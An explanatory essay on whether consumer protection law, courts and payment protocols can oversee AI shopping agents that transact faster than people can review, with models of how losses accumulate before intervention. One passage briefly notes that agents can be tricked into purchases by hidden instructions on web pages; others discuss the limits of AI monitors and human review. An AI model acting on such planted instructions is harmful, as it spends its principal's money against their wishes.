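# Whether consumer protection and courts can oversee economic transactions made at machine speed

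## How consumers are protected, and how software came to transact for them

Consumer protection consists of the laws and private rules that govern dealings between people who buy for themselves and the firms that sell to them. It includes rules on advertising, the right to return goods, bank procedures for reversing card payments, and the agencies and courts that act against firms that cheat. Nearly all of it developed around a person who looks at an offer, decides, later notices if something has gone wrong, and complains. This process takes at least days, and a lawsuit may take years.

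Software has taken over parts of this sequence in stages. Banks have long paid recurring bills automatically, and programs trade shares and adjust prices in online shops without human approval. The latest step is the AI agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as a purchase, without a person approving each one. The person or firm it acts for is its principal, and the principal's instructions and limits, such as a budget or a list of permitted goods, are its mandate.

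Some lawyers and technologists argue that consumer protection and the courts cannot keep up with transactions made at machine speed, meaning too fast for a person to review each one before it takes effect. Whether that is true depends partly on what these institutions expect people to do, and when.

### Four tools and the person each one assumes

Before a contract is made, the law protects consumers through disclosure and consent. Sellers must state the price and main features of what they sell and may not make false claims, and the law then treats the buyer's agreement as informed. Buyers are expected to look and compare before paying. In *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher identify one premise behind false-advertising statutes, loan disclosures and nutrition labels: "Somewhere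 in the transaction, a person is deliberating." This premise always overstated how much buyers deliberate, since few people read terms of sale. Bartholomew and Becher grant that a software agent can read terms that no shopper would finish and weigh thousands of reviews. They worry more that a retail platform that controls the agent will steer it towards the platform's own goods, and that shoppers will find a biased algorithm harder to catch than a biased salesperson.

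A withdrawal period lets the buyer cancel after the sale without giving a reason. In the European Union, it runs for 14 days after delivery for most goods bought online. American federal law has no general equivalent for online sales; its three-day rule covers sales at the door and in similar settings. The withdrawal period is designed for a buyer who opens the parcel, reconsiders and cancels before the deadline. A buyer who does not know that an order exists cannot do this, but the period still runs.

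Buyers can seek a refund or dispute a charge when the goods never came, the goods were faulty, or they never agreed to the charge. The buyer has to notice the problem, usually from the parcel or the bank statement, and then write to the seller. If that fails, a cardholder can ask the bank for a chargeback, which reverses a card payment under the card network's dispute rules. For electronic transfers from a bank account, protection under American law depends on whether the consumer authorised the payment. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Fenwick, note in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that nobody has settled how this test applies to a software agent that strays from its instructions.

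Public enforcement addresses problems that individual buyers cannot handle alone. An agency such as the US Federal Trade Commission gathers complaints until a pattern appears, investigates the firm, and then settles or sues, and courts decide the contested cases. Buyers can also sue on their own. All of this depends on enough people noticing the problem and complaining, and on the defendant still having money when the judgment comes.

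Disclosure is a prior control, a rule or limit that applies before a transaction takes effect. The other tools are mainly after-the-fact remedies, meaning refunds, cancellations, damages awards or penalties that follow a completed transaction. An agency or court can also order a firm to stop a practice, which helps later buyers more than those who have already paid.

People who automate payments and trading rely on a different kind of prior control. An exposure cap sets a fixed limit on how much an agent or firm can spend or trade. A circuit breaker automatically halts transactions when a measured quantity, such as a share price, crosses a threshold. Human confirmation requires a person to approve a transaction before it takes effect. Exposure caps and circuit breakers need no person at the moment of the transaction, which is much of their appeal.

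### One purchase, from mandate to delivery

A person might tell an agent to buy a certain pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. This example comes from the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the guide to AP2, a standard Google announced in September 2025 for payments by agents. AP2 is one of a family of commerce protocols, which are shared technical standards that agents, merchants and payment firms use to exchange offers, permissions and payments.

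The agent must first repeat back to the person what it understands it should buy, and the person confirms, with a fingerprint for instance, that it may go ahead in their absence. They do this on a screen that runs on conventional, predictable code with no language model involved. The confirmation produces two signed records, which AP2 also calls mandates. The Checkout Mandate sets out the conditions on the goods and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate sets out the conditions on the money, such as the budget, and goes to the firms that handle the payment. AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, calls both mandates "open" at this stage because they do not yet refer to a particular basket at a particular price. It recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows.

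A commerce protocol lets a shopping agent place an order without loading web pages made for people and typing into their forms. The merchant publishes a machine-readable list of the services its system offers, and the agent sends an order in a fixed format and gets a priced basket back. In *Under the Hood*, Handa and Gupta (2026), both of Google, describe how this works in the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google developed with Shopify, Walmart and other retailers. Their demonstration agent finds a flower shop's checkout service, orders a $35 bouquet and applies a discount code that lowers the price to $31.50. The flower shop, not the AI platform, remains the seller of record.

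When the price of the shoes falls to $95, the merchant signs the basket. A principal who is present sees the basket and signs for it. If the principal is absent, the agent signs with its own key and attaches the open mandates as proof of its authority. The merchant's software checks the basket against the conditions on the goods, and the payment firms check the amount against the conditions on the money. A merchant who is unsure whether the order fits, perhaps because the request named no exact product, can make the principal come back and confirm, and the bank can demand an identity check. If neither steps in, no person reviews the agent's order.

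The merchant returns a signed receipt for the order, the payment processor returns another for the payment, and the merchant ships the shoes. The *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, a rival standard that the payments company Stripe publishes with OpenAI, adds messages that track confirmation, shipping, delivery and refunds. No human is certain to be involved again until the parcel arrives.

This is a better paper trail than most human purchases leave. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together can establish what each party saw and agreed to. But AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the records or how a bank would obtain them, and Klungness and colleagues point out that such a trail is untested in court. The records also prove only that the basket met the stated conditions, so if the principal forgot to mention the width, narrow shoes at $95 will pass every check.

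The products on sale in 2026 mostly keep the customer involved in purchases. Stripe's developer guide *Enable agents to spend* describes how this works in Link, the company's digital wallet. The agent files a "spend request" that gives the amount and an explanation of at least 100 characters for the customer to read. The customer has 30 minutes to answer, and the agent in the guide's example checks for a reply every two seconds. If the customer approves, Link issues a single-use card number. If shipping costs push the price above the approved amount, the agent has to ask again.

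According to its help page, Link requires a passkey or a face or fingerprint scan for each approval, so that only a human can give it. But the approval covers only the amount, and users are responsible for everything the agent buys, "even if they accidentally purchase a different product". Someone who receives the wrong shoes can complain to Link if the charge was wrong, to the merchant if the delivery was wrong, or to the agent's provider if the choice was wrong. The buyer has to work out which it was, using Link's log of the agent's actions.

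Per-purchase approval may not last. In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Stripe announces plans to let customers cap an agent's spending and decide which purchases it may make without further approval. Link's product page already offers the option to approve a budget and leave the rest to the agent, which seems to conflict with the help page.

### From microseconds to years

Most AI shopping agents take seconds or minutes per step, rather than milliseconds, because they wait for a language model to produce the next action and then for a web page or a merchant's system to respond. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* cites an entrepreneur, Juozas Kaziukėnas, who inspected the code of Meta's agent and found it slow and fragile when it browses ordinary websites, but exact when it can use Shopify's structured catalogue. The table gives rough orders of magnitude.

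| Process | Usual duration | Order of magnitude in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| An exchange's trading engine handles an order | Microseconds | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ |
| An AI agent takes one step of a shopping task | Seconds to minutes | 1 to 10² |
| A person approves a purchase | Seconds to half an hour | 10 to 10³ |
| A consumer withdraws from an online purchase (EU) | Up to 14 days after delivery | Up to 10⁶ |
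| A buyer disputes a card payment | Weeks to months | 10⁶ to 10⁷ |
| A court or agency decides a case | Months to years | 10⁷ to 10⁸ |

A trading engine and a shopping agent differ more in speed than the agent and the human who approves its purchases, so evidence from stock markets may not apply to shopping.

Slowness offers only modest protection, though. An agent that needs ten minutes per purchase is hardly quicker than a person, but if nobody checks on it, it can make 144 purchases in a day and more than 4,000 before the monthly card statement arrives. The damage depends on the response lag, which is the time it takes, after the first wrong transaction, to detect the problem, decide what to do and stop the series. An exposure cap limits the damage even when the lag is long. For example, a $1,000 cap stops a run of mistaken $200 purchases after the fifth.

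Machine speed therefore depends on the reviewer as much as on the software. An agent that buys a pair of shoes for an attentive owner is not operating at machine speed, but a thousand such agents under a single supervisor may well be.

### Buying agents in late 2026

The first attempt to sell to a mass market through a chatbot went badly. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025 so that ChatGPT users could buy without leaving the chat, but in March 2026 it moved purchases to connected apps. Many people had researched products in ChatGPT but relatively few had paid there, according to Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pulls back from in-chat shopping as ecommerce reality bites* (2026). Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that, also in March, Shopify's president told investors that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling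 through AI tools. In May, a scan of more than three million websites found 26 with the files that UCP requires, according to PPC Land.

Those numbers are already out of date. Meta released Muse, a personal agent that browses, sends email and shops, on 8 September 2026. Two weeks later it ranked first in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, though a retail analyst quoted in CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* would not call it a tipping point. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the agent. He said that a quarter of them used it daily and that shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Demand so exceeded expectations that Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits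 in the first week. These are Meta's own figures, and they don't include the number of purchases, so total spending can't be calculated. Still, they describe far more use than Instant Checkout ever had.

OpenAI's rival product, Dots, also dates from September and was at first open only to subscribers on a $100-a-month plan. On 2 December OpenAI extended it to the $20 plan and to Europe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots can browse, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Availability is a poor guide to how many people let such software buy things for them. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Market forecasts by vendors and consultancies do not help to establish how many people do, because they measure expectations rather than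 use.

Agents can also help consumers with complaints, including by finding refunds that many people would never have looked for. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television bought weeks earlier is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

For now, Muse, the most visible of these agents, needs the user's approval before it pays. Stripe, which supplies the payment system, says that users approve the total of every purchase in the chat, and that the single-use card it issues for shops that do not take Link works only for the approved purchase. Meta launched Muse in Britain in November, and GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) describes a separate approval for each purchase there too, even for shoppers who have already saved a payment method. According to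 PPC Land, Muse's designers required approval only for actions that are hard to undo, because they thought constant prompts train people to approve without reading.

In the wider market, too, the most common form of AI-assisted buying requires the user to explicitly approve each payment, according to *When AI Clicks “Pay”* by the law firm Sheppard Mullin. Systems that buy by themselves once preset conditions hold, such as a target price, are less common, as are agents that receive only a goal and choose the purchases. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a protocol that would let consumers' agents deal directly with businesses' agents.

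Even when consumers still approve each purchase, using agents at scale risks correlated errors, in which many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model, a data source or a rule. Suppose, for illustration, that a faulty update caused one in a thousand of Muse's roughly 2.5 million daily users to make one wrong $200 purchase. Together, these 2,500 people would lose $500,000 in a day. Each would see one odd charge that they had approved, and few would have reason to suspect that anyone else was affected.

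Whether existing protections can cope with transactions like these depends on three empirical questions. Does anyone notice the harm while it is still small? Can whoever notices it get the transactions stopped quickly, or do more go through while people decide what to do? Can buyers who lost money recover it from a party they can identify and that is able to pay?

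## The theoretical argument that law and deliberation need human time

The argument that consumer protection and the courts cannot keep up with machines draws on both political theory and law. It has five premises, though no single author defends the whole argument.

1. Consumer protection and the courts depend on people who notice a problem, complain, hear both sides and decide, and this takes days to years.
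2. AI agents transact faster, or in larger numbers, than people can review.
3. An error repeats until someone stops it, so losses grow throughout the response lag.
4. Remedies that come afterwards neither repay buyers in full nor give firms enough reason to prevent the error.
5. Courts and agencies cannot speed up to match without giving up the deliberation that makes their decisions fair.

If all five premises hold, institutions of this kind cannot adequately oversee transactions at machine speed. Premise 1 mostly describes how the law works, though the time each step takes is measurable. Premises 2, 3 and 4 are empirical, and premise 4 is the easiest to test by argument because economists have a theory of when it should be true. Premise 5 mixes a fact about how quickly people can deliberate with a value judgement about how much deliberation a fair decision needs.

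### Political institutions and the pace of society

Long before software could make purchases, political theorists argued that institutions depend on a certain pace of life. The founders of modern liberal democracies expected the executive to act quickly and legislatures and courts to take their time. Political scientist William Scheuerman's *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* argues that a faster pace of life has upset the balance between them. His 2024 chapter, *Time and the Separation of Powers*, compares this division of roles to finely tuned clockwork that social acceleration disrupts.

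The reasoning is clearest in Scheuerman's 2002 article *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed*. Legislators write rules in advance, so they need to be able to roughly foresee the future, and the faster society changes, the sooner their statutes go out of date. Lawmaking is also deliberately slow. Two chambers and an executive veto give more people a hearing before a bill becomes law, and amending the US Constitution takes far longer still. Franklin Roosevelt, urged to seek an amendment for the New Deal, replied that the country could no longer allow itself "the luxury of twenty-year lags". When legislation falls behind, judges reinterpret old texts, until it becomes hard to tell interpretation from new law. The executive gains the most power, because political thinkers since Machiavelli have credited it with the ability to act fast.

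Scheuerman writes about constitutional change, so applying the idea to shopping is an analogy. If the analogy holds, power over commerce should drift from agencies and courts to platforms and payment firms, because their software can block a transaction at machine speed.

Scheuerman also raises doubts that bear on premise 5. Modern executives consist of many competing offices and are often slow. Large groups can now exchange views in minutes, whereas Alexander Hamilton's contemporaries waited weeks for a letter. So the link between deliberation and slowness may be weaker than tradition suggests. It is weaker still in court, where cases take time both because evidence must be weighed and because the parties wait for a hearing date, and fairness requires only the weighing. Scheuerman says that only systematic empirical research could show whether acceleration has strengthened the executive.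 More than a decade later, the political scientist Kees van Kersbergen, in *SLOMODEMO proposal*, a plan for such research, still found that social acceleration theory "lacks causal and empirical precision".

Lawyers who study technology have their own version of this argument, the "pacing problem". Gary Marchant, a law professor who did much to establish the term, argued in 2011 that the problem arises because legislators write many laws as if technology stood still, and because legislatures, regulators and courts have become slower to adjust them. David Collingridge described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and firms depend on it and changing it is expensive.

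In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, the law professor Christoph Busch (2026) sees the same dilemma in shopping by AI agents. Busch thinks acting too late is now the greater danger, and points to the EU's main platform laws, which came after intervention had become difficult and costly. The paper is part of a think-tank series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though Busch is solely responsible for its views.

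The pacing problem concerns how fast technology changes, not how fast a transaction completes. A refund rule from the 1970s can handle a purchase made in a millisecond if the buyer notices it and the bank can still reverse the payment. Even a recent statute does not help a buyer who never learns that an order exists. Outdated rules are a problem, but they do not by themselves mean that remedies after the event must fail.

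### Legal doctrines and the human actor

Courts mainly use three standards to decide whether someone must pay for harm. In *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2015), the law professor Yesha Yadav argues that all three fit algorithmic trading badly. An intent standard requires proof of what the trader meant to do, but someone who programs a strategy in advance may have had no particular order in mind. Negligence depends on whether the trader took reasonable care. Even careful programmers cannot predict how their software will interact with everyone else's, so a small slip may cause an enormous loss without anyone having been careless. Strict liability makes the trader pay regardless of fault. Yadav worries that firms would have to pay for errors they could not have prevented, in amounts some could not afford, and that useful traders might leave the market.

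Her argument applies less well to ordinary purchases. A wrong order for shoes does not usually set off a cascade of other orders, so its cost is easier to trace. Fault also matters less often in contract law. A shop that sends the wrong shoes owes the buyer a remedy however careful it was. The case is harder when the shop did everything right and the agent chose badly.

A key question is who is liable for an AI agent's actions. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor control. Traditional agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, also binds a principal only to acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. Narrow instructions make the limits of that authority clear. For example, an agent told to buy one pair of size 42 shoes for under $100 has no authority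 to buy two. An instruction to "make $1 million" on a retail website sets almost no limits. Hadfield and Koh expect instructions to become more general, and they doubt that users will be able to reliably control what their agents do.

Busch starts with online shoppers, whom EU law requires to acknowledge explicitly that an order obliges them to pay, typically by clicking a button. An agent that orders through a commerce protocol does not use the button, and it is unclear whether it can give the acknowledgement on the shopper's behalf. The EU's new rules on withdrawing from a contract online raise the same difficulty, because merchants cannot comply with on-screen requirements when a sale involves no screen.

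This gap is serious but has little to do with speed. It would arise even with an agent that took a week over each purchase, and legislators could close it by rewriting the rule for machine-readable messages. Busch thinks agents could even reduce some risks to shoppers, since they are presumably immune to emotional advertising and may be harder to rush with countdown timers. Agents may also have their own weaknesses, such as being tricked into a purchase by hidden instructions on a web page.

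Speed matters more in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026), which examines how a principal can control an agent. With human agents, principals offer incentives, monitor the work and punish misconduct. Incentives such as a share of the profits rely on self-interest, which software may not have, and they address disloyalty when the more likely problem is incompetence. Monitoring becomes costly when agents act at superhuman speed and scale, and harder when they make mistakes that no supervisor would think to look for. A second AI agent could monitor the first at the same speed, but it might fail in the same ways, and people who rely on it would be worse off when it did. Even after monitoring finds a problem, someone still has to decide what to do and stop the agent, so fast detection shortens only part of the response lag.

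The last difficulty Kolt raises is punishment. A principal can dismiss a human agent, and courts can fine or imprison one. These penalties do not deter software that does not value money, freedom or reputation. Switching it off may also be costly once a business depends on it. Kolt still considers agents partly transparent, because they can automatically record everything they do and researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with human employees.

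Other concerns involve what must be in place before anyone can bring a claim. Hadfield and Koh observe that the institutions behind markets were "built by and for human agents". A company, for example, must register with a state before it can sue or be sued, and they found no comparable system of identity and registration for AI agents. Google's payment standard, AP2, now supplies part of this for purchases that use its signed mandates, which tie the order to a principal who confirmed it. There is no such link when an agent fills in ordinary web forms.

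Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and the law professor David Hoffman make the broadest version of this complaint in their paper *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming*. According to AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, they argue that courts and regulators will apply doctrines that nobody designed for autonomous agents, probably with costly, fragmented and unpredictable results. They are predicting that the law will be expensive, not that it will be unable to act. In an interview described in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), Hoffman notes that courts have always adapted old doctrines to new technology case by case. According to the same article, it is an open question whether that will be enough for agents.

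McCormack has an interest in the answer because she heads AAA-ICDR, which provides arbitration and other ways to settle disputes out of court. She also co-wrote the white paper for the Legal Context Protocol, a proposed standard for recording the terms and jurisdiction of each sale. Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem* claims that none of the more than twenty commerce protocols in existence in March 2026 addresses what happens when a transaction goes wrong. This is overstated. The protocol that Stripe publishes with OpenAI has messages that track refunds, and AP2's signed records can serve as evidence in a dispute. But the refund messages do not settle who was entitled to a refund.

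### Deterrence without real-time oversight

The counterargument starts from the fact that law rarely acts in real time. Judges don't stop careless drivers before they crash, for example. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who point out that criminal law punishes bank robbers but does not search everyone who enters a bank. The prospect of a penalty makes people take precautions in advance, at whatever speed their activity requires. If this works for the firms that build and run agents, the slowness of courts does not matter much.

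It also answers part of Kolt's worry about punishment. Although a fine doesn't deter software, it matters a good deal to the company that sells the software, and that company can change the code. Kolt acknowledges in a footnote that producers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to their reputation, and includes liability among the remedies.

Deterrence does not always work. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell examined when it should, comparing liability, under which victims sue after the harm, with regulation, under which an agency sets rules beforehand. Liability can work when victims can identify whoever caused the harm and are likely to sue, and when that party can pay and knows the risk at least as well as a regulator would. It then costs less to administer, because courts handle only cases where something went wrong, while inspectors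 must also visit careful parties. The case for regulation is stronger when those conditions fail. Shavell expected most serious risks to require a combination of both.

A simplified version of the reasoning fits in one line. A firm that cares only about its expected costs will buy a precaution if

*c* < *Δp* × min(*qh*, *w*)

where *c* is the yearly cost of the precaution, *Δp* is how much it reduces the yearly chance of an accident, *h* is the harm an accident would do, *q* is the share of that harm for which victims obtain compensation, and *w* is what the firm owns. The term min(*qh*, *w*) is the smaller of the two amounts, because victims cannot collect more than the firm has. For society as a whole the precaution is worthwhile whenever *c* is less than *Δp* × *h*.

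Suppose a product has a one-in-ten chance each year of a fault that would cost buyers $2 million, and a check costing $100,000 a year would remove that risk. The check prevents an expected loss of $200,000 a year, so the firm ought to buy it, and it will if it expects to compensate everyone. Slow courts make little difference. If payment comes three years late and the firm discounts future costs at 5% a year, its expected bill falls only to about $173,000, which is still more than the check costs. But if victims recover just 40% of their losses, the expected bill is $80,000 and the firm does without the check. The same happens if every victim sues successfully but the firm has only $800,000 to pay them.

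Speed enters the formula mainly through *h*. If the fault runs ten times as long before anyone stops it, it costs buyers $20 million. A wealthy firm that expects to pay in full now faces an expected bill of $2 million and has far more reason to buy the check. The firm with $800,000 still faces an expected bill of $80,000, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Machine speed therefore strengthens deterrence only for firms that can pay.

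Existing engineering may reduce the risk further. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that current technical and legal controls, combined with steady improvements in training, can meet the demands of law and society. They do not think courts should treat software as a human agent, because they fear this would let companies escape responsibility. They use agency law to identify harms and ask how software can avoid them. Much of their answer relies on application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed sets of requests that one program accepts from another. If an agent tries to order a thousand pizzas, a stock example in this debate, the restaurant's server can refuse. Online retail in the United States, worth more than $1 trillion a year, already uses such controls to verify remote purchases and limit bots.

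This is a good reply to fears that agents will run wild, but a weaker one to fears that they will make ordinary bad purchases. A merchant sets up its API to protect itself, so it has good reason to reject a stolen card but little reason to reject a genuine order that the buyer will regret. Desai and Riedl concede that speed may lead agents to make mistakes at a greater rate and cost than people do. They also find that computer science has no counterpart to the duty of loyalty that human agents owe their principals, and propose that developers add one when they train agents. And because APIs screen transactions before they go through, their success would show that commerce can be safe at machine speed, but not that refunds and lawsuits make it safe.

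Clemens's *Agentic Commerce is Coming*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argues that existing laws should largely apply because fraud, unauthorised transactions and similar problems are not new to digital payments. Courts will work out the details. Clemens makes a large exception for Regulation E, the American rule on disputed electronic transfers. He argues that, as written, it would leave consumers unable to dispute what their agents buy, even if an agent ordered the wrong item or paid an absurd price that a shop had listed by mistake. Lawyers at Fenwick regard the point as unsettled. If Clemens is right, the consumer is best placed to notice the error but cannot make anyone pay for it, and *q* for those purchases is close to zero until the regulator changes the rule.

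### Transactions that escape deterrence

Suppose a large, solvent platform's agent orders two of everything for a day. Customers see the duplicates and complain, and the platform's logs confirm the fault, so each of Shavell's conditions holds. Premises 1 to 3 are still true, because the courts are slow, the agent acted too fast for anyone to review its orders, and the losses grew until someone stopped it. But when the platform decided how much testing to do, it knew it would have to pay for such losses, so premise 4 is false. The conclusion therefore fails, and the courts do not need to be faster in this case.

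Deterrence weakens first where victims do not notice that they have been wronged. In the earlier illustration of a faulty update, Meta could easily cover the $500,000 loss, but each of the 2,500 buyers might blame their own carelessness for a wrong $200 purchase. An agent that quietly favours its provider's partners is even harder to catch, because the buyer gets a good product and never sees the better offer. That problem, too, would exist at any speed.

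Consumer Finance Monitor expects new kinds of litigation, including class actions over errors repeated across thousands or millions of transactions. This repetition can help victims as well as harm them, because one faulty instruction could explain all the losses and lawyers would need to prove it only once. In the United States, however, many companies' standard terms rule out class actions and require individual arbitration, which few people would go through over a $200 loss.

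Small firms that run fast agents pose a different problem. Their assets stay the same while the harm they could cause grows with every hour that a fault goes unnoticed, so a start-up can do far more damage than it could pay for. Even a large developer might be in this position if thousands of businesses used its model and a correlated error affected them all. Hadfield and Koh explain that such errors are worse than the usual kind because copies of one agent all make the same mistake, whereas buyers' independent mistakes largely cancel out across a big market when they lean in no particular direction.

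Some victims will not know whom to sue. A bad purchase may involve a model developer, an agent provider, a merchant and a payment firm, each of which can blame the others, and Kolt adds that agents may create further agents to do part of the work. How the buyer paid then matters a great deal, because a cardholder can ask the bank for a chargeback without proving which company's software failed. Someone whose agent paid in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency, may have made a payment that nobody can reverse, perhaps to a seller who cannot be found.

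Knowledge of the risk is the hardest condition to assess. The company that runs an agent normally understands it better than any regulator, which favours liability. But if the agent behaves in ways its developer did not expect, the company will underestimate *Δp* and spend too little on precautions. A regulator would be no better at prescribing the right repair. It could still require an exposure cap, which limits the loss whatever the cause.

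For transactions like these, premise 4 still holds, but the argument shows only that refunds and lawsuits are not enough on their own, which is narrower than the conclusion it set out to prove. Law as a whole may still be enough, since Shavell's answer to failed deterrence is regulation, which is also law. A legislature can debate a spending limit for two years, and software can then enforce it in a microsecond. People deliberate over the rule rather than each purchase, which considerably weakens premise 5. The pacing problem then returns in its original form, because a limit that suits one year's agents may not suit the next year's.

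Theory cannot determine how many transactions fall into this group. In the example of the $100,000 check, the solvent firm takes the precaution only if victims recover more than half of their losses. Arguments about the nature of law or deliberation cannot establish whether real buyers recover that much, or how large a loss can grow before someone notices it.

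## Mathematical models of how errors accumulate before anyone intervenes

In the simplest model, the loss from a faulty automated system depends on four quantities:

*L* = *r* × *e* × *a* × *T*

Here *L* is the expected total loss, *r* is the number of transactions per second, *e* is the share that are wrong, *a* is the average loss per wrong transaction, and *T* is the response lag in seconds.

A hypothetical company's software places 200 orders a second for its customers. A fault makes 1% of the orders wrong, and each wrong order costs $40, so the customers lose $80 a second. If staff stop the software after 45 minutes, about as long as the trading firm Knight Capital took to stop its own in 2012, the loss is $216,000. If the fault runs for 14 days, the length of the EU withdrawal period, the loss is about $97 million.

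| Symbol | Meaning | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | Transactions per second | Rate limits set by merchants, exchanges or payment firms |
| *e* | Share of transactions that are wrong | Testing, human confirmation, and liability that makes testing worth its cost |
| *a* | Average loss on each wrong transaction | Limits on the size of a purchase, refunds and returns |
| *T* | Response lag | Automatic monitoring, circuit breakers, complaint systems, and powers to order a halt |

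Halving any of the four factors halves the loss, but some are easier to change than others. Engineers would struggle to make working software a thousand times more accurate, but replacing a two-week complaint process with an alarm that stops the software within 20 minutes shortens the lag a thousandfold.

### Where the lag comes from

Detection takes time because a monitor needs several observations to tell a fault from ordinary variation. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical trading agent whose fault will carry it past a borrowing limit in 20 seconds. A monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds needs about 35 checks, or 3.5 seconds, to raise the alarm, and the system then reacts in 0.05 seconds. If the same monitor checks every 30 seconds, 35 checks take more than 17 minutes, and the agent passes the limit long before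 the alarm.

Human confirmation can prevent wrong transactions, but the delay it adds can also make correct ones worse. *AllPath* (2026) describes an AI trading agent in use, where human approval of orders took roughly 20 to 120 minutes. Some prices had moved by then, and one order meant for a price above $1,050 went through at $1,038.

Human approval also needs enough people. If each check takes 30 seconds, the hypothetical company would need 6,000 reviewers working at once to approve 200 orders a second. Its customers could manage this if each approved only their own few orders, but a central supervisor could not. Even with enough reviewers, approval may become automatic. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents produce more than people can review. Reviewers tire, trust the output too much and stop forming their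 own view, possibly long before anything visibly fails.

### Why an exposure cap works without fast detection

An exposure cap *C* changes the formula to

*L* ≤ min(*r* × *e* × *a* × *T*, *C*)

The loss can't exceed the smaller of the two amounts, however long the lag. The software only has to count what it has spent, which it can do exactly and at any speed, and nobody has to recognise that a purchase was wrong.

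The limit holds only if a wrong transaction can't cost more than the amount spent, which is normally true of buying goods but not of trading with borrowed money. The cap must also not renew before someone notices the errors. A $500 cap that renews every month allows a loss of $1,500 if no one notices for three months. A cap on each household does little to limit the total, since a million households with $500 caps could still lose $500 million.

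Spending caps suit small buyers better than large ones. If the hypothetical company's orders average $100, it spends $20,000 a second, or $54 million in the 45 minutes it takes to lose $216,000. A cap low enough to stop the fault at that point would also block many good orders, so a company like this needs to monitor errors as well as spending.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that guardrails for AI agents must be set up in advance, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant and people often cannot oversee them in real time. An exposure cap is about the simplest such guardrail.

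The basic formula treats errors as separate events that arrive at a steady rate. Four mechanisms can make the outcome worse.

### Chains of steps

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to complete one purchase, and a single bad step can spoil the result. If each of *m* steps succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, they all succeed with probability *s*ᵐ. At 99% reliability per step, at least one step in a 50-step task fails about 40% of the time, although many failed tasks will end with nothing bought.

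Checks along the way raise *s*, the reliability per step. If a check after every step caught and repaired 80% of errors, *s* would rise from 99% to 99.8%, and the chance of completing all 50 steps correctly would rise to about 90%. Regulators can require such checks, and merchants and banks already make some when they receive an order.

Real agents do not follow the formula closely. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on synthetic software tasks, both singly and in chains. The models passed 93% of single tasks. If errors were independent, they would have passed about 41% of the 20-task chains, but they passed 74%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not recheck every intermediate task. The rest probably arises because a model that succeeds at the early tasks in a given setting tends to succeed at the later ones too.

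Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found a better fit, with success declining roughly as the formula predicts in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But most of the models were old or small by 2026 standards. Their accuracy per step also fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third, which is inconsistent with a constant *s*.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Toby Ord, 2025) suggested that agents might fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. Ord later concluded that the rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the usual curves of success against task length cannot show that the rate falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. In four experiments on two open models, Zhao also found that a step can become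 less reliable just because the task is longer. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions.

Agents do not reliably notice their own errors. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model analyse the full records of 95 failed runs. The original error typically appeared less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because the sample excludes runs in which an agent corrected itself in time, these figures do not measure how often self-correction works. They do suggest that an independent checker could often have caught the error much earlier from information already in the record.

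### Errors that trigger more errors

One agent's mistake can become another agent's input. If each error causes *n* further errors on average, the expected total from a single error is

1 + *n* + *n*² + *n*³ + … = 1/(1 − *n*) when *n* is below 1.

At *n* = 0.5 the total is 2, and at *n* = 0.9 it is 10. The basic loss must be multiplied by this total. When *n* is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite, and above 1 a cascade may keep growing until someone stops it or the agents run out of money.

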